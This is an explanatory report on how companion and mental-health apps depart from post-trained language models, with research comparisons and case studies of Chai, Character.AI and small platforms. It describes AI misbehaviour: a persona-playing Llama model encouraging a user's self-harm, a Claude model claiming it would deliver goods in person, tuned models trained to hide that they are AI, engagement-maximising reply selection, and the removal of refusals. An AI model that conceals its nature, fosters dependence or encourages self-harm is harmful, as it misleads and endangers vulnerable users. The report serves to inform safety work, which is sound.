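# Safety lost when companion and mental-health apps avoid post-trained models

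## What post-training adds and how apps avoid it

Companion apps let people have ongoing personal conversations with an artificial character, who may be a friend, a partner or a figure from fiction. Mental-health apps offer something closer to coaching or counselling. Many apps of both kinds run on large language models, which are programs that produce text one small piece at a time. The companies behind ChatGPT and Claude release a model only after a long period of further training, called post-training, which gives it the habits and limits of an assistant. Some companion and mental-health developers skip this training, undo part of it or lay a character over it because they want a product that sounds more like a person than a standard assistant does.

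### How developers make a chatbot

Developers first pre-train a model on an enormous body of text, such as books, news articles, code and web forums, by having it repeatedly predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). Each error leads to a small change in the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. The result is called a base model. According to *Controllable AI* (2026), a model acquires most of its general abilities at this stage, before anyone has adapted it to a task.

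To predict what people write, a model needs some representation of people. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), of Anthropic, illustrate this in *The Persona Selection Model* with a story in which a woman asks an ex-colleague to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. To continue the story plausibly, a model has to keep track of what each character wants and believes. The researchers call the characters that a model can simulate in this way personas.

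Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining, and it usually starts with supervised fine-tuning. The developer collects prompts, pairs each with a good reply, and trains the model on these pairs with the same kind of prediction used in pretraining. This shapes how a model responds more than what it can do. The Allen Institute for AI has published the complete recipe for one family of open models, whose weights anyone can download and retrain. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) lists about 2.15 million example prompts for the chat version. Much of the list is mathematics, code and general conversation, and about 110,000 prompts, or 5%, concern safety.

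Training on example replies has limits. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that safety, politeness and tone are hard to pin down as one correct response. It is easier to compare two replies and pick the better one. In the classic method, a second model learns from many such comparisons to score any reply, and the developer then adjusts the chatbot's weights to maximise the average score of its own replies. Direct preference optimisation is a shortcut that trains the chatbot on the compared pairs without building the scoring model.

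Olmo 3's developers trained it on example answers, then on preference pairs, then with rewards, and measured safety after each stage. On their safety tests, the larger chat model scored 92.1 out of 100 after the example answers, 88.9 after the preference pairs and 89.5 after the rewards, while the smaller one scored 89.5, 89.9 and 87.6. In this family, the example answers brought safety to about its final level, and the later stages produced no net gain. Other developers rely more on rewards for safety, so the pattern may not be general.

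Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put instructions and worked reasoning into the last part of Olmo 3's base training to prepare the model for post-training. A recent base model may therefore act somewhat more like an assistant than the textbook definition suggests.

### What the later stages teach

The most basic lesson is to answer as one speaker. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, describe the text that a base model imitates with a formula:

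p(u | c) = ∫ p(u | c, z) p(z | c) dz

Here c is the conversation so far, u is the next message, and z stands for whoever might be writing it, including that person's mood and aims. Producing a message amounts to sampling a plausible speaker and then something that speaker would write. Post-training makes the personality in z largely independent of c, so the model replies in the same voice whatever came before. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public description of how its models should behave, expresses this as a design rule that the model plays only one participant in a conversation, the assistant.

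Refusal means declining to do what a user asks because it would cause harm. A model can also refuse only part of a request. With GPT-5, OpenAI introduced safe completions, a training method that teaches a model to give a partial or high-level answer where the full detail would be unsafe.

Noticing danger is harder to teach, because people in trouble often speak indirectly. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes written guides that set out what such conversations look like and how good replies differ from bad ones. More than 170 clinicians supported the work, some by writing ideal replies and others by rating the model's. Two clinicians agreed on whether a reply was desirable 71 to 77% of the time, so the training target is somewhat imprecise. Seven months later, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*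 (2026) reported further training on risk that builds up over a conversation, where a request that looks ordinary on its own means something else after earlier signs of distress.

Developers also train models to direct people to human help. Anthropic wants Claude to respond with care to people who express suicidal thoughts and to point them to helplines, professionals, or trusted friends and family. During training, Anthropic rewards suitable answers, which it defines partly through human feedback and partly through its own description of the character Claude should have.

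Post-training also teaches models to say that they are AIs. Most pre-training text comes from humans, so models tend to write as if they were human, and even thorough post-training does not completely remove this tendency. Marks and colleagues mention a Claude model running a vending-machine business that told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie.

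### An invented example

In a hypothetical case, a companion app user writes late one evening that nobody would notice if they were gone. The user mentions no plan and does not use the word "suicide."

A base model treats this as the latest line in a chat log and predicts the next one, which could come from many kinds of people. A friend might protest, another lonely person might say they feel the same, someone half paying attention might make a joke, and occasionally someone is cruel. Suppose (these figures are also invented) that of every hundred people who might answer, sixty would comfort the writer, twenty-five would commiserate, ten would change the subject and five would jeer. A model that had learned those proportions perfectly would jeer at about five users in a hundred, and that would be a success by the standard of its training.

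If the app's framing text presents the speaker as a devoted partner, the model becomes more likely to write devoted replies. The character might say that it would notice the user's absence, that it would be lost without the user, or that the two of them need nobody else. Such replies are warm and would be acceptable in a romance story, but they do nothing to find out whether the user is in danger, and they steer the user away from other people.

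A post-trained assistant would usually acknowledge the user's pain, ask directly whether they are thinking about suicide, and suggest a helpline or a person they trust, though post-training does not guarantee this reply. OpenAI's training guidance includes paying closer attention to indirect signals of suicide risk. A base model can also reply in this supportive way. Anthropic compared base and post-trained versions of some open models and found that the base versions already associate assistant-like behaviour with therapists, consultants and coaches.

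### Five ways to depart from the maker's model

The five routes below are ordered by how far they take an app from a fully post-trained model, from nearest to farthest. The order is not a ranking of danger, because each route has its own risks.

The smallest change is a persona prompt, a set of hidden instructions telling the model which character to play. It leaves the weights unchanged, so everything the maker taught is still present. What the prompt can override depends on the maker. OpenAI's 2025 document ranks instructions in five levels: root rules, which nobody can override, then system, developer, user and guideline. In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a version organised around five values. A companion app's persona prompt counts as a developer instruction. It can change the model's name or manner of speaking and set aside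 many defaults, but it should not allow anything that a root rule forbids. For ChatGPT itself, OpenAI promised that customisation would override nothing above the guideline level. It encouraged but did not require outside developers to follow the same principle, and it acknowledged that its models did not yet fully match the document.

Even a post-trained model can become less safe when it plays a character. Anthropic had three open models, from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, play 275 character types and measured how far each character was from the assistant in the models' internal activity. The models rarely went along with harmful requests when playing characters close to the assistant, but often did when playing some of the distant ones. In thousands of simulated conversations, the models stayed close to the assistant when discussing code and drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations.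 One Llama model began acting as a distressed user's romantic partner and eventually encouraged the user's thoughts of self-harm. Anthropic describes such models as "only loosely tethered" to the assistant. The finding may not apply as strongly to the largest closed models, but companion apps are built mainly for emotional conversation.

Role-play fine-tuning and warmth tuning go further because they change the model's weights. The developer takes a post-trained model and continues training it on replies in a character's voice, or on especially affectionate ones. Model makers do something similar. The RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training* (2026) describes training traits and values into the weights to give the model a stable personality in every conversation, whereas a persona prompt works only while it is in the input. General knowledge and the habit of taking turns should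 survive an app developer's tuning, but how much of the safety training survives is harder to predict. Marks and colleagues suggest considering what sort of character would give the reply in a training example, and expecting the model to become more like that character in general. They cite experiments in which training a model to write insecure code also led it to express a wish to harm people. This wider misbehaviour did not appear when the training prompts openly asked for insecure code.

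Applying that reasoning to companions is an extrapolation, though a natural one. Thousands of replies from an adoring partner portray someone who seldom disagrees and has no reason to send the user to anyone else. The effect on the rest of the model's behaviour might be smaller if the training presents the replies as a part played on request.

An app can also start from an open model whose refusals somebody has removed. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) showed that this can be done to 13 open chat models with little effect on their other abilities. The model converses as fluently as before. It may also keep some crisis handling, since recognising despair and naming a helpline are separate behaviours from declining a request. But if a user in danger asks for something harmful, the model is likely to give a competent answer, which a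 cruder model might fail to do.

Lightly tuning a base model skips the maker's post-training. The app developer instead trains the model on a modest set of conversations, usually chosen for style or character, which teach it to take turns and keep up a personality. The model keeps its general knowledge and any assistant-like behavior it picked up in pre-training. If the conversations include no safety examples, the tuning has no equivalent of Olmo 3's 110,000 safety prompts. A model playing a caring character may still say caring things to someone in crisis, because caring people write that way. Whether it also asks about danger and points the person to help would depend on the character.

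The most extreme way to avoid post-training is to prompt a raw base model with a transcript, as developers did before post-training became standard. Marks and colleagues recall a 2021 prompt made up of fourteen sample conversations in which an assistant behaved helpfully. The user's message was added as the next turn, and the model continued the pattern. This produces a rudimentary assistant, which Anthropic describes as pure role-play at this stage. The model may imitate whatever caution the transcript shows, but nothing else keeps it in the role. Kang and colleagues, who recommend base models for simulating human users in research, report that these models sometimes drift off topic and can lose track of a speaker's state of mind over a long conversation.

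Raw base models appear to be rare in consumer products, though nobody seems to have counted. One likely reason is that they tend to wander. Another is limited supply. Ettinger and colleagues note that Qwen 3 32B, a popular open model, has no released base version. Most worries about "unaligned" companion apps therefore concern models that keep some of their post-training, and outsiders cannot easily tell how much.

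### The layer outside the model

A persona prompt is text that goes into a model. A safety filter is a separate program that checks the messages going into or out of the model and can block, replace or escalate them. The filter works the same way whether the model is a careful assistant or a base model.

Anthropic's Claude.ai has all these parts. Instructions at the start of each conversation include guidance on sensitive subjects, reward training shapes the model, and a small separate model scans conversations for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. When it detects them, the site shows a banner with helplines and other sources of human support. The scanner and banner are part of Claude.ai, so a developer who builds a companion on the same model cannot assume they come with the model.

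Filters can do more than show a banner. OpenAI moves some sensitive conversations to a safer model, and since May 2026 it has used a specially trained model to write short notes about earlier warning signs, which ChatGPT then takes into account. Kang and colleagues tested a closer combination of models for their simulated users, in which a base model writes several candidate messages and a post-trained model picks one without rewriting it. A companion developer could use the same design to keep a human-sounding voice while an assistant model judges which reply to send, but this only works if at least one of the candidates is good.

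Because of these layers, an app's behaviour is weak evidence about its model. A filter may have blocked a harmful reply, or a persona prompt may have made the model's replies worse. To test how Claude itself handles talk of suicide, Anthropic ran it without the usual opening instructions, and Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that carried a clear risk. Someone testing a companion app from outside usually can't switch off its instructions or filter.

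## Why less post-trained models sound more human

Post-training makes a model safer but also gives it a recognisable manner, so developers who want a companion to sound like a person may be wary of it. Several research groups have compared base models with their post-trained versions and found that the post-trained versions were usually less humanlike. The gap varied widely by model and measure, and some of the measures capture differences that a companion user would never notice.

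### From many speakers to one

Kang and colleagues call a base model a persona mixture model because the next message could come from many possible speakers, and the conversation so far makes some of them more likely than others. If the conversation is a single greeting, almost anyone could have written it, so many speakers remain plausible and the replies vary widely. A longer conversation rules most of them out. After thirty messages from a sarcastic night-shift nurse, the plausible speakers are mainly people who write like one. The researchers call this narrowing "binding", and they found that short samples of a person's dialogue can achieve it. A list of traits such as age and occupation binds much more loosely, because many different people fit the list.

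Pretraining keeps all these speakers available because it heavily penalises a model for missing any of them. The loss is the average of −log p(u | c) over real text, where p(u | c) is the probability the model gives to text u in context c. Because −log p grows without limit as p approaches zero, a model that gave almost no probability to some kind of speaker would have a high loss whenever that kind of speaker appeared in the data. Minimising the loss therefore favours covering every kind of speaker in the data, including people who are rude, vague or off the subject.

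Reward training instead narrows the range of replies, because a model's average score is highest when it always gives the best-scoring reply. In the invented case of the user who writes late at night that nobody would notice if they were gone, raters would probably score comforting replies highest, and training would push their share from 60% towards 100%. This would remove the jeering replies, as intended, but also the clumsy, heartfelt ones a friend might send, and the remaining comforting replies would grow more alike. Developers usually penalise a model for moving too far from its starting point, which slows this narrowing but doesn't stop it.

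Not all of the narrowing serves safety. *Narrative Flattening* (2026), a study of fiction written by language models, reviews earlier work on the causes of this sameness. One group argues that human raters systematically prefer familiar text. Another traced the names, settings and professions that recur in AI stories to the preference data used in post-training rather than the pretraining text. Some of the assistant's voice may therefore come from raters' preference for familiar text, and a developer could in principle remove that part without changing refusals or crisis handling.

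### Base and post-trained versions side by side

To test their account, Kang and colleagues compared seven base models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families with their post-trained versions. They took real conversations, removed a message that a person had written, and had each model write eight replacements. The conversations came from five collections:

- Reddit threads;
- WildChat, which holds people's chats with ChatGPT;
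- LMSYS-Chat, a similar collection covering other chatbots;
- MultiWOZ, in which people look for restaurants and attractions and make bookings;
- DialOp, in which two people plan a trip.

The first three datasets supplied 1,024 conversations each, MultiWOZ supplied 807 test points, and DialOp supplied 306. The base models received only the transcript and continued it. The post-trained models also received an instruction to continue as the user.

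One measure was perplexity, which expresses how improbable a text is according to a model. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. A perplexity of 10 means the model's uncertainty was, on average, equivalent to a choice among ten equally likely tokens. A model that has learned how people write should assign about the same perplexity to human messages as to the messages it generates.

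MAUVE, the second measure, compares two collections of text. A program turns each message into a list of numbers that represents its content, sorts the lists into clusters, and checks whether human and model messages fall into the clusters in similar proportions. The score drops if the model misses kinds of message that people write or produces kinds that they rarely write. A score of 1 means that the two collections are statistically indistinguishable. Another measure, the Vendi score, was used to estimate how many of the eight replacements were really different from one another.

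The table gives the Reddit results for six of the pairs, with the base model's figure first and the post-trained model's second.

| Model | Perplexity of human messages | Perplexity of its own messages | MAUVE | Distinct messages out of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.2 → 23.2 | 19.3 → 6.9 | 0.97 → 0.69 | 6.4 → 4.8 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 10.7 → 13.4 | 17.2 → 10.4 | 0.97 → 0.90 | 6.2 → 5.1 |
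| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.7 → 36.8 | 17.9 → 2.9 | 0.96 → 0.41 | 6.5 → 4.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 12.9 → 32.2 | 16.5 → 2.8 | 0.97 → 0.77 | 6.4 → 4.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.5 → 129.9 | 23.3 → 3.8 | 0.96 → 0.75 | 6.5 → 3.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 13.3 → 86.0 | 21.2 → 3.3 | 0.96 → 0.78 | 6.3 → 3.3 |

The post-trained Qwen models wrote very confidently in a style that people on Reddit seldom use. Mistral's model changed much less, so the loss of human style seems to depend heavily on how each maker post-trains its models. On WildChat, unlike on Reddit, the post-trained Llama and Mistral models gave human messages a lower perplexity than their own, although their MAUVE scores still fell. On MultiWOZ, where people mostly state what they want to book, the post-trained Qwen2.5 models scored slightly higher on MAUVE than their base versions.

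Post-trained models tend to put everything relevant into their first reply. In one trip-planning conversation, one participant had a private list of wishes, including outdoor seating, and the other opened by asking how they were. The real person replied that they were fine and thanked the other, and so did the base model. The post-trained model replied that it was good and immediately added a request for places with outdoor seating that were careful about COVID. Across the DialOp conversations, post-trained models expressed between 2.8 and 6.6 of their assigned wishes per message, compared with about 0.9 for people. Part of that gap comes from the counting, because post-trained models tended to repeat the list's wording, which the automatic annotator detected more easily than paraphrases.

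The models in these experiments imitated users, whereas a companion replies to them. The same mechanism should make a base model's companion character sound more natural, but this is an inference from the results, because Kang and colleagues did not have people talk to the models and say which they would rather keep talking to.

*Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (Anand, Singh and colleagues, 2026) provides similar evidence from ordinary prose. It had base and post-trained models continue the same human-written openings of news articles, college essays, opinion pieces, scientific abstracts and stories. It kept only continuations close in length to the human original and excluded base-model text that had broken down. Pangram, the most accurate of the AI-text detectors tested, flagged 98.5% of the post-trained continuations as AI-written and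 9.2% of the base ones. GPTZero flagged 84.5% and 2.9%, respectively. The post-trained text also shared fewer long word sequences with a large collection of writing from before 2023 than the base text did. This comparison avoids a possible bias in the detectors, which may have been trained on more chatbot prose because chatbots produce most of the AI text in circulation.

A base model still only approximates a human writer. *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (2026) compared 13 models, including some base models, with human text on 24 features of style, such as numbered lists and sentences that begin with "However". On average, a model differed from people by more than 10% on about 20 of the 24 features, and every model did so on at least 15. This count doesn't show how large each difference is. The largest was in a post-trained Olmo model, which used headings about two thousand times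 as often as people do.

### Predicting what people choose

The largest comparison, *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026), tested base and post-trained versions of Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 models on transcripts from hundreds of psychology experiments. The transcripts contain about 26 million responses from 208,021 participants. In one task, people pressed one key if a string of letters was an English word and another if it was not. The researchers gave each model the transcript up to a response and recorded the probability the model assigned to what the person did.

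Post-trained models predicted people less well than base models in almost every direct comparison. The gap in Cohen's d (the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the individual scores) averaged 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions, 0.14 for models trained to reason at length and 0.07 for models trained to handle images. Within the Qwen family, the gap for instruction training grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5, while the base models got better at predicting people.

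These effects are consistent but very small. Psychologists conventionally call a d of 0.2 small. If both models' scores followed bell curves of equal width, a d of 0.11 would mean that a random score from the post-trained model was worse than one from the base model about 53% of the time, and a d of 0.16 would mean 54 to 55%. With no difference, it would be 50%. The widening over time also comes from a single model family.

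In the study, models' single best guess about what a person would do was right less often after post-training, so overconfidence that misses the randomness in how people act can't fully explain the gap between post-trained and base models. The gap was largest in experiments on language and on reasoning. People rely on mental shortcuts and make predictable mistakes, and training that rewards correct answers probably overwrites what a base model had learned about those mistakes. Telling the models a participant's age, gender, nationality, education and diagnoses made almost no difference, which fits Kang and colleagues' point that a list of traits gives little information about one person.

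Further training can also improve how well a model predicts people. Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur, a model that researchers had tuned on human choices from earlier experiments. On tasks outside its training data, Centaur predicted people better than it had before the tuning, by an average d of 0.28. The effect depends on the target of the training, and makers of assistants mostly reward correct and helpful answers.

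None of this measures whether people enjoy the conversation. Human behaviour includes mistakes, such as pressing the wrong key in a word test, that nobody wants from a companion. People also do not reliably prefer the more human of two texts. In *Too Good to Be Real?*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) edited AI-written answers to remove laboured explanations and compared them with human answers from Reddit, Quora and the Chinese site Zhihu. Judges preferred the edited AI answers in 67.4% of comparisons, although they more often identified the real answers as human.

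*HumT DumT* (Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky, 2025) found a similar split among users of general assistants. It scored how human-like a text was by how much more probable the text was after "he said" or "she said" than after "it said". Across more than 400,000 examples, users tended to prefer the less human-like reply. In a smaller study, participants found phrases like "happy to help" wordy, and thought it misleading for a machine to say it could imagine a feeling. But the human-like replies scored higher on warmth and social closeness. Companion users want both, so they may well prefer the more human-like reply.

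Cheng and colleagues also found that chatbot replies sounded more like a person talking than ordinary web text did, which they attribute to post-training. This is compatible with the other studies, which concern a different kind of human-likeness. Post-training can make a model chattier and more personal while also making all its replies sound like the same speaker. A single reply may seem friendly, but the sameness shows after a few weeks, and companion users are the people most likely to stay that long.

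### When the giveaway is a safety behaviour

An app developer can change a model's voice without starting from a base model. In *Enhancing Human-Like Responses in Large Language Models*, Çalık and Akkus (2025) took three small post-trained models and gave each a few hours of further training on two graphics processors. To create the training data, one large Llama model wrote questions and another answered each question twice, once instructed to chat like a friend and once instructed to be formal and impersonal. The researchers trained the models on the resulting 10,884 pairs of answers using direct preference optimisation, with the friendly answer as the preferred one.

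In an online vote, people compared an answer from a tuned model with one from the original model and picked the one that sounded more human. They chose the tuned Llama model 89.6% of the time, the tuned Qwen model 89.5% and the tuned Mistral model 79.6%. The result is limited because the 2,000 votes came mostly from high-school students whose first language was not English, and the 500 test questions came from the same process as the training questions. The formal answers used in training were also stiffer than most assistants' default answers, with openings such as "Good day". Even so, margins this wide are hard to attribute to the choice of voters.

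Çalık and Akkus attribute part of the difference to phrases such as "I am just a language model", which the original models kept producing and the tuned ones avoided. The tuned models avoided them because the instructions for the friendly answers in their training data said to behave as a human and not to mention being an AI. In one pair, the preferred answer recalls good advice from an invented grandmother, while the rejected answer truthfully explains that a language model has no personal experiences.

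Preference training of this kind raises the probability of the whole preferred reply relative to the rejected one, without separating the slang from the missing disclosure. A developer who wants only a relaxed tone can therefore also train a model to hide what it is. The training can also discourage other things that assistants do and people in casual conversation do not. The researchers list "As a digital assistant, I cannot answer" as another shortcoming, but that phrase is both a disclosure and a refusal. Asking directly about suicide or suggesting a helpline can also sound out of character in a chat between friends. If the formal examples include these responses and the friendly ones never do, tuning towards the friendly examples may make them less likely. Çalık and Akkus tested general ability and not safety, so their experiment cannot show whether this happened.

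The tuned models did get worse at following instructions. On a test of whether a model obeys explicit requests about the form of its answer, scores fell by about nine points for the Llama and Mistral models and by three for the Qwen model, while knowledge and reasoning scores barely changed. App developers often write their safety rules as instructions, so a model that follows instructions less closely could break those rules even if it still refuses harmful requests.

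A chatbot can still sound human while disclosing what it is. In another training pair, the speaker in the friendly answer to a question about daily routine mentions in passing that it is just a chatbot, then carries on chatting about television. The researchers could have asked for more answers this relaxed and honest. The original models sounded less human partly because they disclosed that they were AI and partly because they did so in stiff, repeated wording.

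### A human voice from more training

Fully post-trained models can also pass as people with no change to their weights. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), judges tried to tell a model from a human participant by texting with both. GPT-4.5 and Llama-3.1-405B passed when a persona prompt told them to adopt a human-like character. Without the prompt, they matched the human participants in only one of the two groups of judges. According to *Who are you?* (2026), a later study of imitation games, judges mistook GPT-4.5 with its persona prompt for the human in 73% of games.

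Kang and colleagues object that a score so far above 50% shows that the judges could tell the two apart but mislabeled them. A model can get such a score by always giving the reply that seems most human. Real people's replies vary, and some seem less human than that, so judges choose the model more often. The objection matters if the aim is to reproduce how people write. It matters less to a developer who only needs one convincing character, at least until the user has talked to it long enough to notice the repetition.

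The strongest counter-evidence comes from *Toward Anthropomorphic Dialogue* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026), a project that added post-training to get a more human voice. It tested models on private messaging in Chinese. Each model played a character through 100 conversations, with a set relationship, memories and a simulated clock that let it wait before replying or send a quick second message. Another language model judged each message for qualities such as casual wording, length and fit with the character, and each whole conversation for consistency, emotional tact and natural development. A conversation passed only if it met every criterion.

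The best model without extra training, Gemini-3.5-Flash, passed 32% of the time, ahead of GPT-5.5 at 25% and Claude Opus 4.8 at 10%. Training a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on 16,436 examples of good messaging decisions raised its pass rate from 16% to 19%, and reward training based on the test's own criteria took it to 39%. A smaller Qwen model rose from 0% to 13% with examples and to about 18% with rewards. Reward training narrows an assistant's voice when raters prefer polish, but here it made a model more convincing as a person because the reward was for being convincing.

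With 100 conversations per model, chance could easily account for the seven-point lead over Gemini. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the rise from 19 to 39%, but the reward training used the same characters, scenarios and judge as the test, so some of the gain may be skill at this particular test. Song and colleagues showed that a developer can get a more human voice by adding post-training, but they did not include any base models in the comparison, so a well-prompted base model might do better still.

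Writing natural messages may not be enough to make a model seem human. After training, the smaller Qwen model wrote some of the most natural individual messages of any system, but it kept its facts consistent throughout only 49% of its conversations, compared with 95% for the larger trained model. A companion that writes perfect casual messages but forgets that the user's father has died will not seem human for long. Base models also struggle to keep facts consistent, which is one reason Kang and colleagues pair them with a post-trained model.

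Song and colleagues' test penalizes some unsafe behavior, but also some behavior that makes an app safer. A conversation scores zero if the model gives clearly dangerous advice or mentions being an AI, and loses marks if the character claims expertise it should not have. The judge also marks down anything that sounds like customer service, and the researchers give therapist-like language between casual friends as an example of false empathy. They write that a real product should tell users they are talking to an AI, especially in emotionally vulnerable settings. A developer who reused their reward unchanged would be training the model not to tell users this, and would have to put the disclosure elsewhere in the app.

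## Which apps use such models and what harms have been reported

For most companion apps, there seems to be no public record of which model they use. In *Examining Risks in the AI Companion Application Ecosystem*, Brigham, Qin and Kohno (2026) searched Apple's and Google's app stores in October 2025 and found 489 apps that advertised AI companionship. They tried 30 and read the policies they could find, so they studied only what a user can see, which includes little about the model. Replika, one of the best-known companion apps, warns that its companion cannot give medical advice and says in its policy that the companion may learn from conversations, but neither statement identifies a model. Jupi AI promises not to train on users' conversations but adds that outside model providers might, so another company presumably supplies at least one of its models. Slingshot AI, which makes the therapy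 app Ash, describes its model as a foundation model for psychology, which could mean a model it trained from scratch or an open one it tuned.

Two large character platforms, Chai and Character.AI, have disclosed considerably more.

### Chai: a base model tuned on novels

Chai began in 2021 and built its characters on GPT-J, an open base model with six billion weights from the research group EleutherAI. In the company's own paper *The Chai Platform's AI Safety Framework*, Lu, Korshuk and colleagues (2023) wrote that every chatbot then on the platform ran on GPT-J after further training on novels and other literature. Chai chose novels for their effect on style. In another company paper, *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) wrote that training on standard collections of dialogue made the chatbot bland, while fiction and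 screenplays made it captivating.

This is the clearest public example of an app built by tuning a base model. GPT-J had never been trained as an assistant, so tuning it on novels didn't weaken any such training.

Chai then added a second model that scored replies by how engaging they were likely to be. For a candidate reply r and the conversation so far c, the score was

R(r) = P(y = 1 | r, c)

where y is 1 if the reply counts as engaging and 0 if it does not. The researchers took these labels from users' behaviour instead of paying people to rate replies. Under the simplest scheme, a reply was engaging if the user wrote back. Other schemes used the button that asks for a different reply, or the star ratings that the app occasionally requested. To answer a user, the app generated several candidates (four in one experiment) and showed the one with the highest score. The weights of the GPT-J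 model itself did not change.

Irvine and colleagues tested the scorer on live users by comparing the tuned GPT-J model with and without it. A small scorer trained on 125,000 examples made conversations about 9% longer, and training on 24 million examples raised the gain to about 50%. The largest increase in conversation length was 70%, and the share of new users still active on later days rose by more than 30%.

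Like Chai, Kang and colleagues had a second model choose among a base model's drafts. Their second model was an assistant, while Chai's picked the reply that seemed most likely to keep the user typing. Under the simplest training labels for Chai's model, a reply that persuaded someone to close the app and call a friend would count as a failure.

Before releasing a new character, Chai fed it thousands of logged conversations, ran an automatic classifier over its replies and discarded the character if too many looked unsafe. Lu and colleagues also wrote that Chai had trained the underlying model to give safe responses, so its tuning included some safety examples. Their evidence that these safeguards worked is weak. They counted the share of words in each day's conversations that appeared on a list covering hate, self-harm, sex and violence, and showed that it fell after updates in June 2022,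 October 2022 and March 2023. That share would not rise if a character sent a cruel or manipulative message in ordinary words, but it probably would if a character asked a user directly about suicide.

The present-day Chai is harder to describe. In *Outlasting Noam Shazeer, crowdsourcing Chai AI with >1.4m DAU*, a Latent Space podcast interview from early 2025, founder William Beauchamp said that outside developers could submit models, and that Chai showed each one to 5,000 users and ranked the models by user ratings. The company was evaluating 20 to 50 models a day. It also blended them, for example by sending half of all requests to a clever model and half to a funny one. Two consecutive replies could therefore come from models with different training, and tests of the app a week apart might cover different models.

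### Character.AI: from its own models to open ones

Character.AI opened to the public in 2022 with models it had trained itself. In an August 2024 statement quoted by Willison (2024), the company said it had needed to pre-train its own models and then post-train them for its characters. It now planned to make "greater use of third-party LLMs alongside our own" and to spend more of its effort on post-training. The company had therefore given its early models a full round of post-training, but to play characters rather than to act as assistants.

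Character.AI moved to other companies' models after a $2.7 billion deal in which Google rehired the startup's two founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel de Freitas. Karandeep Anand, who became chief executive in 2025, told *Wired* that year that the company had given up the founders' ambition of building artificial general intelligence. According to Futurism's account of the interview, Anand said the company relied more than ever on open models such as DeepSeek and Meta's Llama. DeepSeek and Meta both release base and post-trained versions, and it is unclear from Anand's reported remarks which kind Character.AI started from.

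*Character.AI Enhances Engagement with New Open-Source Models* (Pinkston, 2025), a company post from August 2025, lists the tuning methods as supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation and reinforcement learning, the same methods that assistant makers use. The company also trained the models to work with less precise numbers, which makes them cheaper to run, and combined more than one model to produce replies. In tests on its users, time on the platform rose 22%, sessions rose 13%, and retention of light users rose 14%. Users gave positive ratings to 60% more messages. The company then released one of the models, PipSqueak, to millions of people.

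This is too much training to call light tuning, but it may have a similar effect on safety if the examples and rewards concern only entertainment. Pinkston reports results only on use and enjoyment, so it is unclear how much of the source model's refusal or crisis handling survived. Pinkston does not name the source model.

Character.AI also switched to open models gradually. In November 2025 it published an account of Kaiju, its family of in-house models, the smallest of which has 13 billion weights. *Character.AI's Kaiju* (Ellis, 2025) reports that the company describes these models as built for both safety and engagement. According to AI Engineer's *Conversational AI and interactive entertainment*, the company was already moving to open models when it published that account. A Character.AI conversation from 2025 may therefore have run on either an in-house or an open model.

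The open models did not reliably please users. 404 Media's *Lobotomized Character AI Is Showing What AI Enshittification Looks Like* reports that the company's feedback thread on PipSqueak 2 had attracted about a thousand comments, almost all negative. The most popular comment called the model "way over dramatic". Angry users are the most likely to comment, but the thread at least shows that a tuned open model can lose the voice that drew people to the app.

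### Small platforms and the Bureau's interviews

Character.AI began phasing out open-ended chat for users under 18 in November 2025, according to TechRadar's *Character.ai launches Stories to keep teens engaged*. Some of those users looked for alternative platforms, and small developers tried to attract those users. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026) is based on interviews with four people who had launched such platforms.

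| Platform | Who built it | Users | Model reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seewa AI | Noé Campo, alone, in Paris | Nearly 400 | None |
| HereHaven | Dennis Colley, in Canada | Mostly aged about 16 to 25 | None |
| OpenCharacter | Minh Luong, alone, in London | About 100,000 | Users could connect their own |
| AICHIKI | Rudolf Fancsiki and his wife, in Romania | Minimum age recently raised from 13 to 16 | None |

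The Bureau describes the models used by only one of the four apps, OpenCharacter. Luong designed it to let users bring any model they liked, including open ones without safety guardrails that would, in Luong's words, "pretty much say anything". This splits responsibility in an unusual way, because the platform supplied the character and the interface while the user chose the model. It is unknown how many of the 100,000 users took up the option, or whether any of them came to harm.

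Luong had read many users' conversations and found them "quite disturbing". Most were romantic or sexual role-play. Luong believed the users were fairly young but had collected no data on their ages. Luong has since sold the platform.

The Bureau also looked through dozens of other companion and role-play sites. It found characters built around incest, coercion and self-harm, including a popular one seeking a "perfect suicide partner". Users usually create such characters by writing a persona prompt, so their existence is not evidence of an unusual model. Safety depends on whether the model plays the character and whether the site removes it.

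Some of the risks the Bureau describes are unrelated to the model and would remain even with a better post-trained one. For example, Seewa AI promised that conversations were encrypted and private, but Campo had access to all of them and read them.

### Why developers choose these models

The founders of both large platforms wanted people to treat their products as companions. In *Universally Accessible Intelligence*, an interview by a16z, which led an investment in Character.AI, Shazeer said it was very important that the product "kind of feels human" and could talk about anything. Shazeer also said that making things up was "not a problem" and compared an AI character to a comic book, which nobody holds to a standard of accuracy. That is a reasonable standard for fiction but a poor one for a character that presents itself as a therapist, as some of Character.AI's did.

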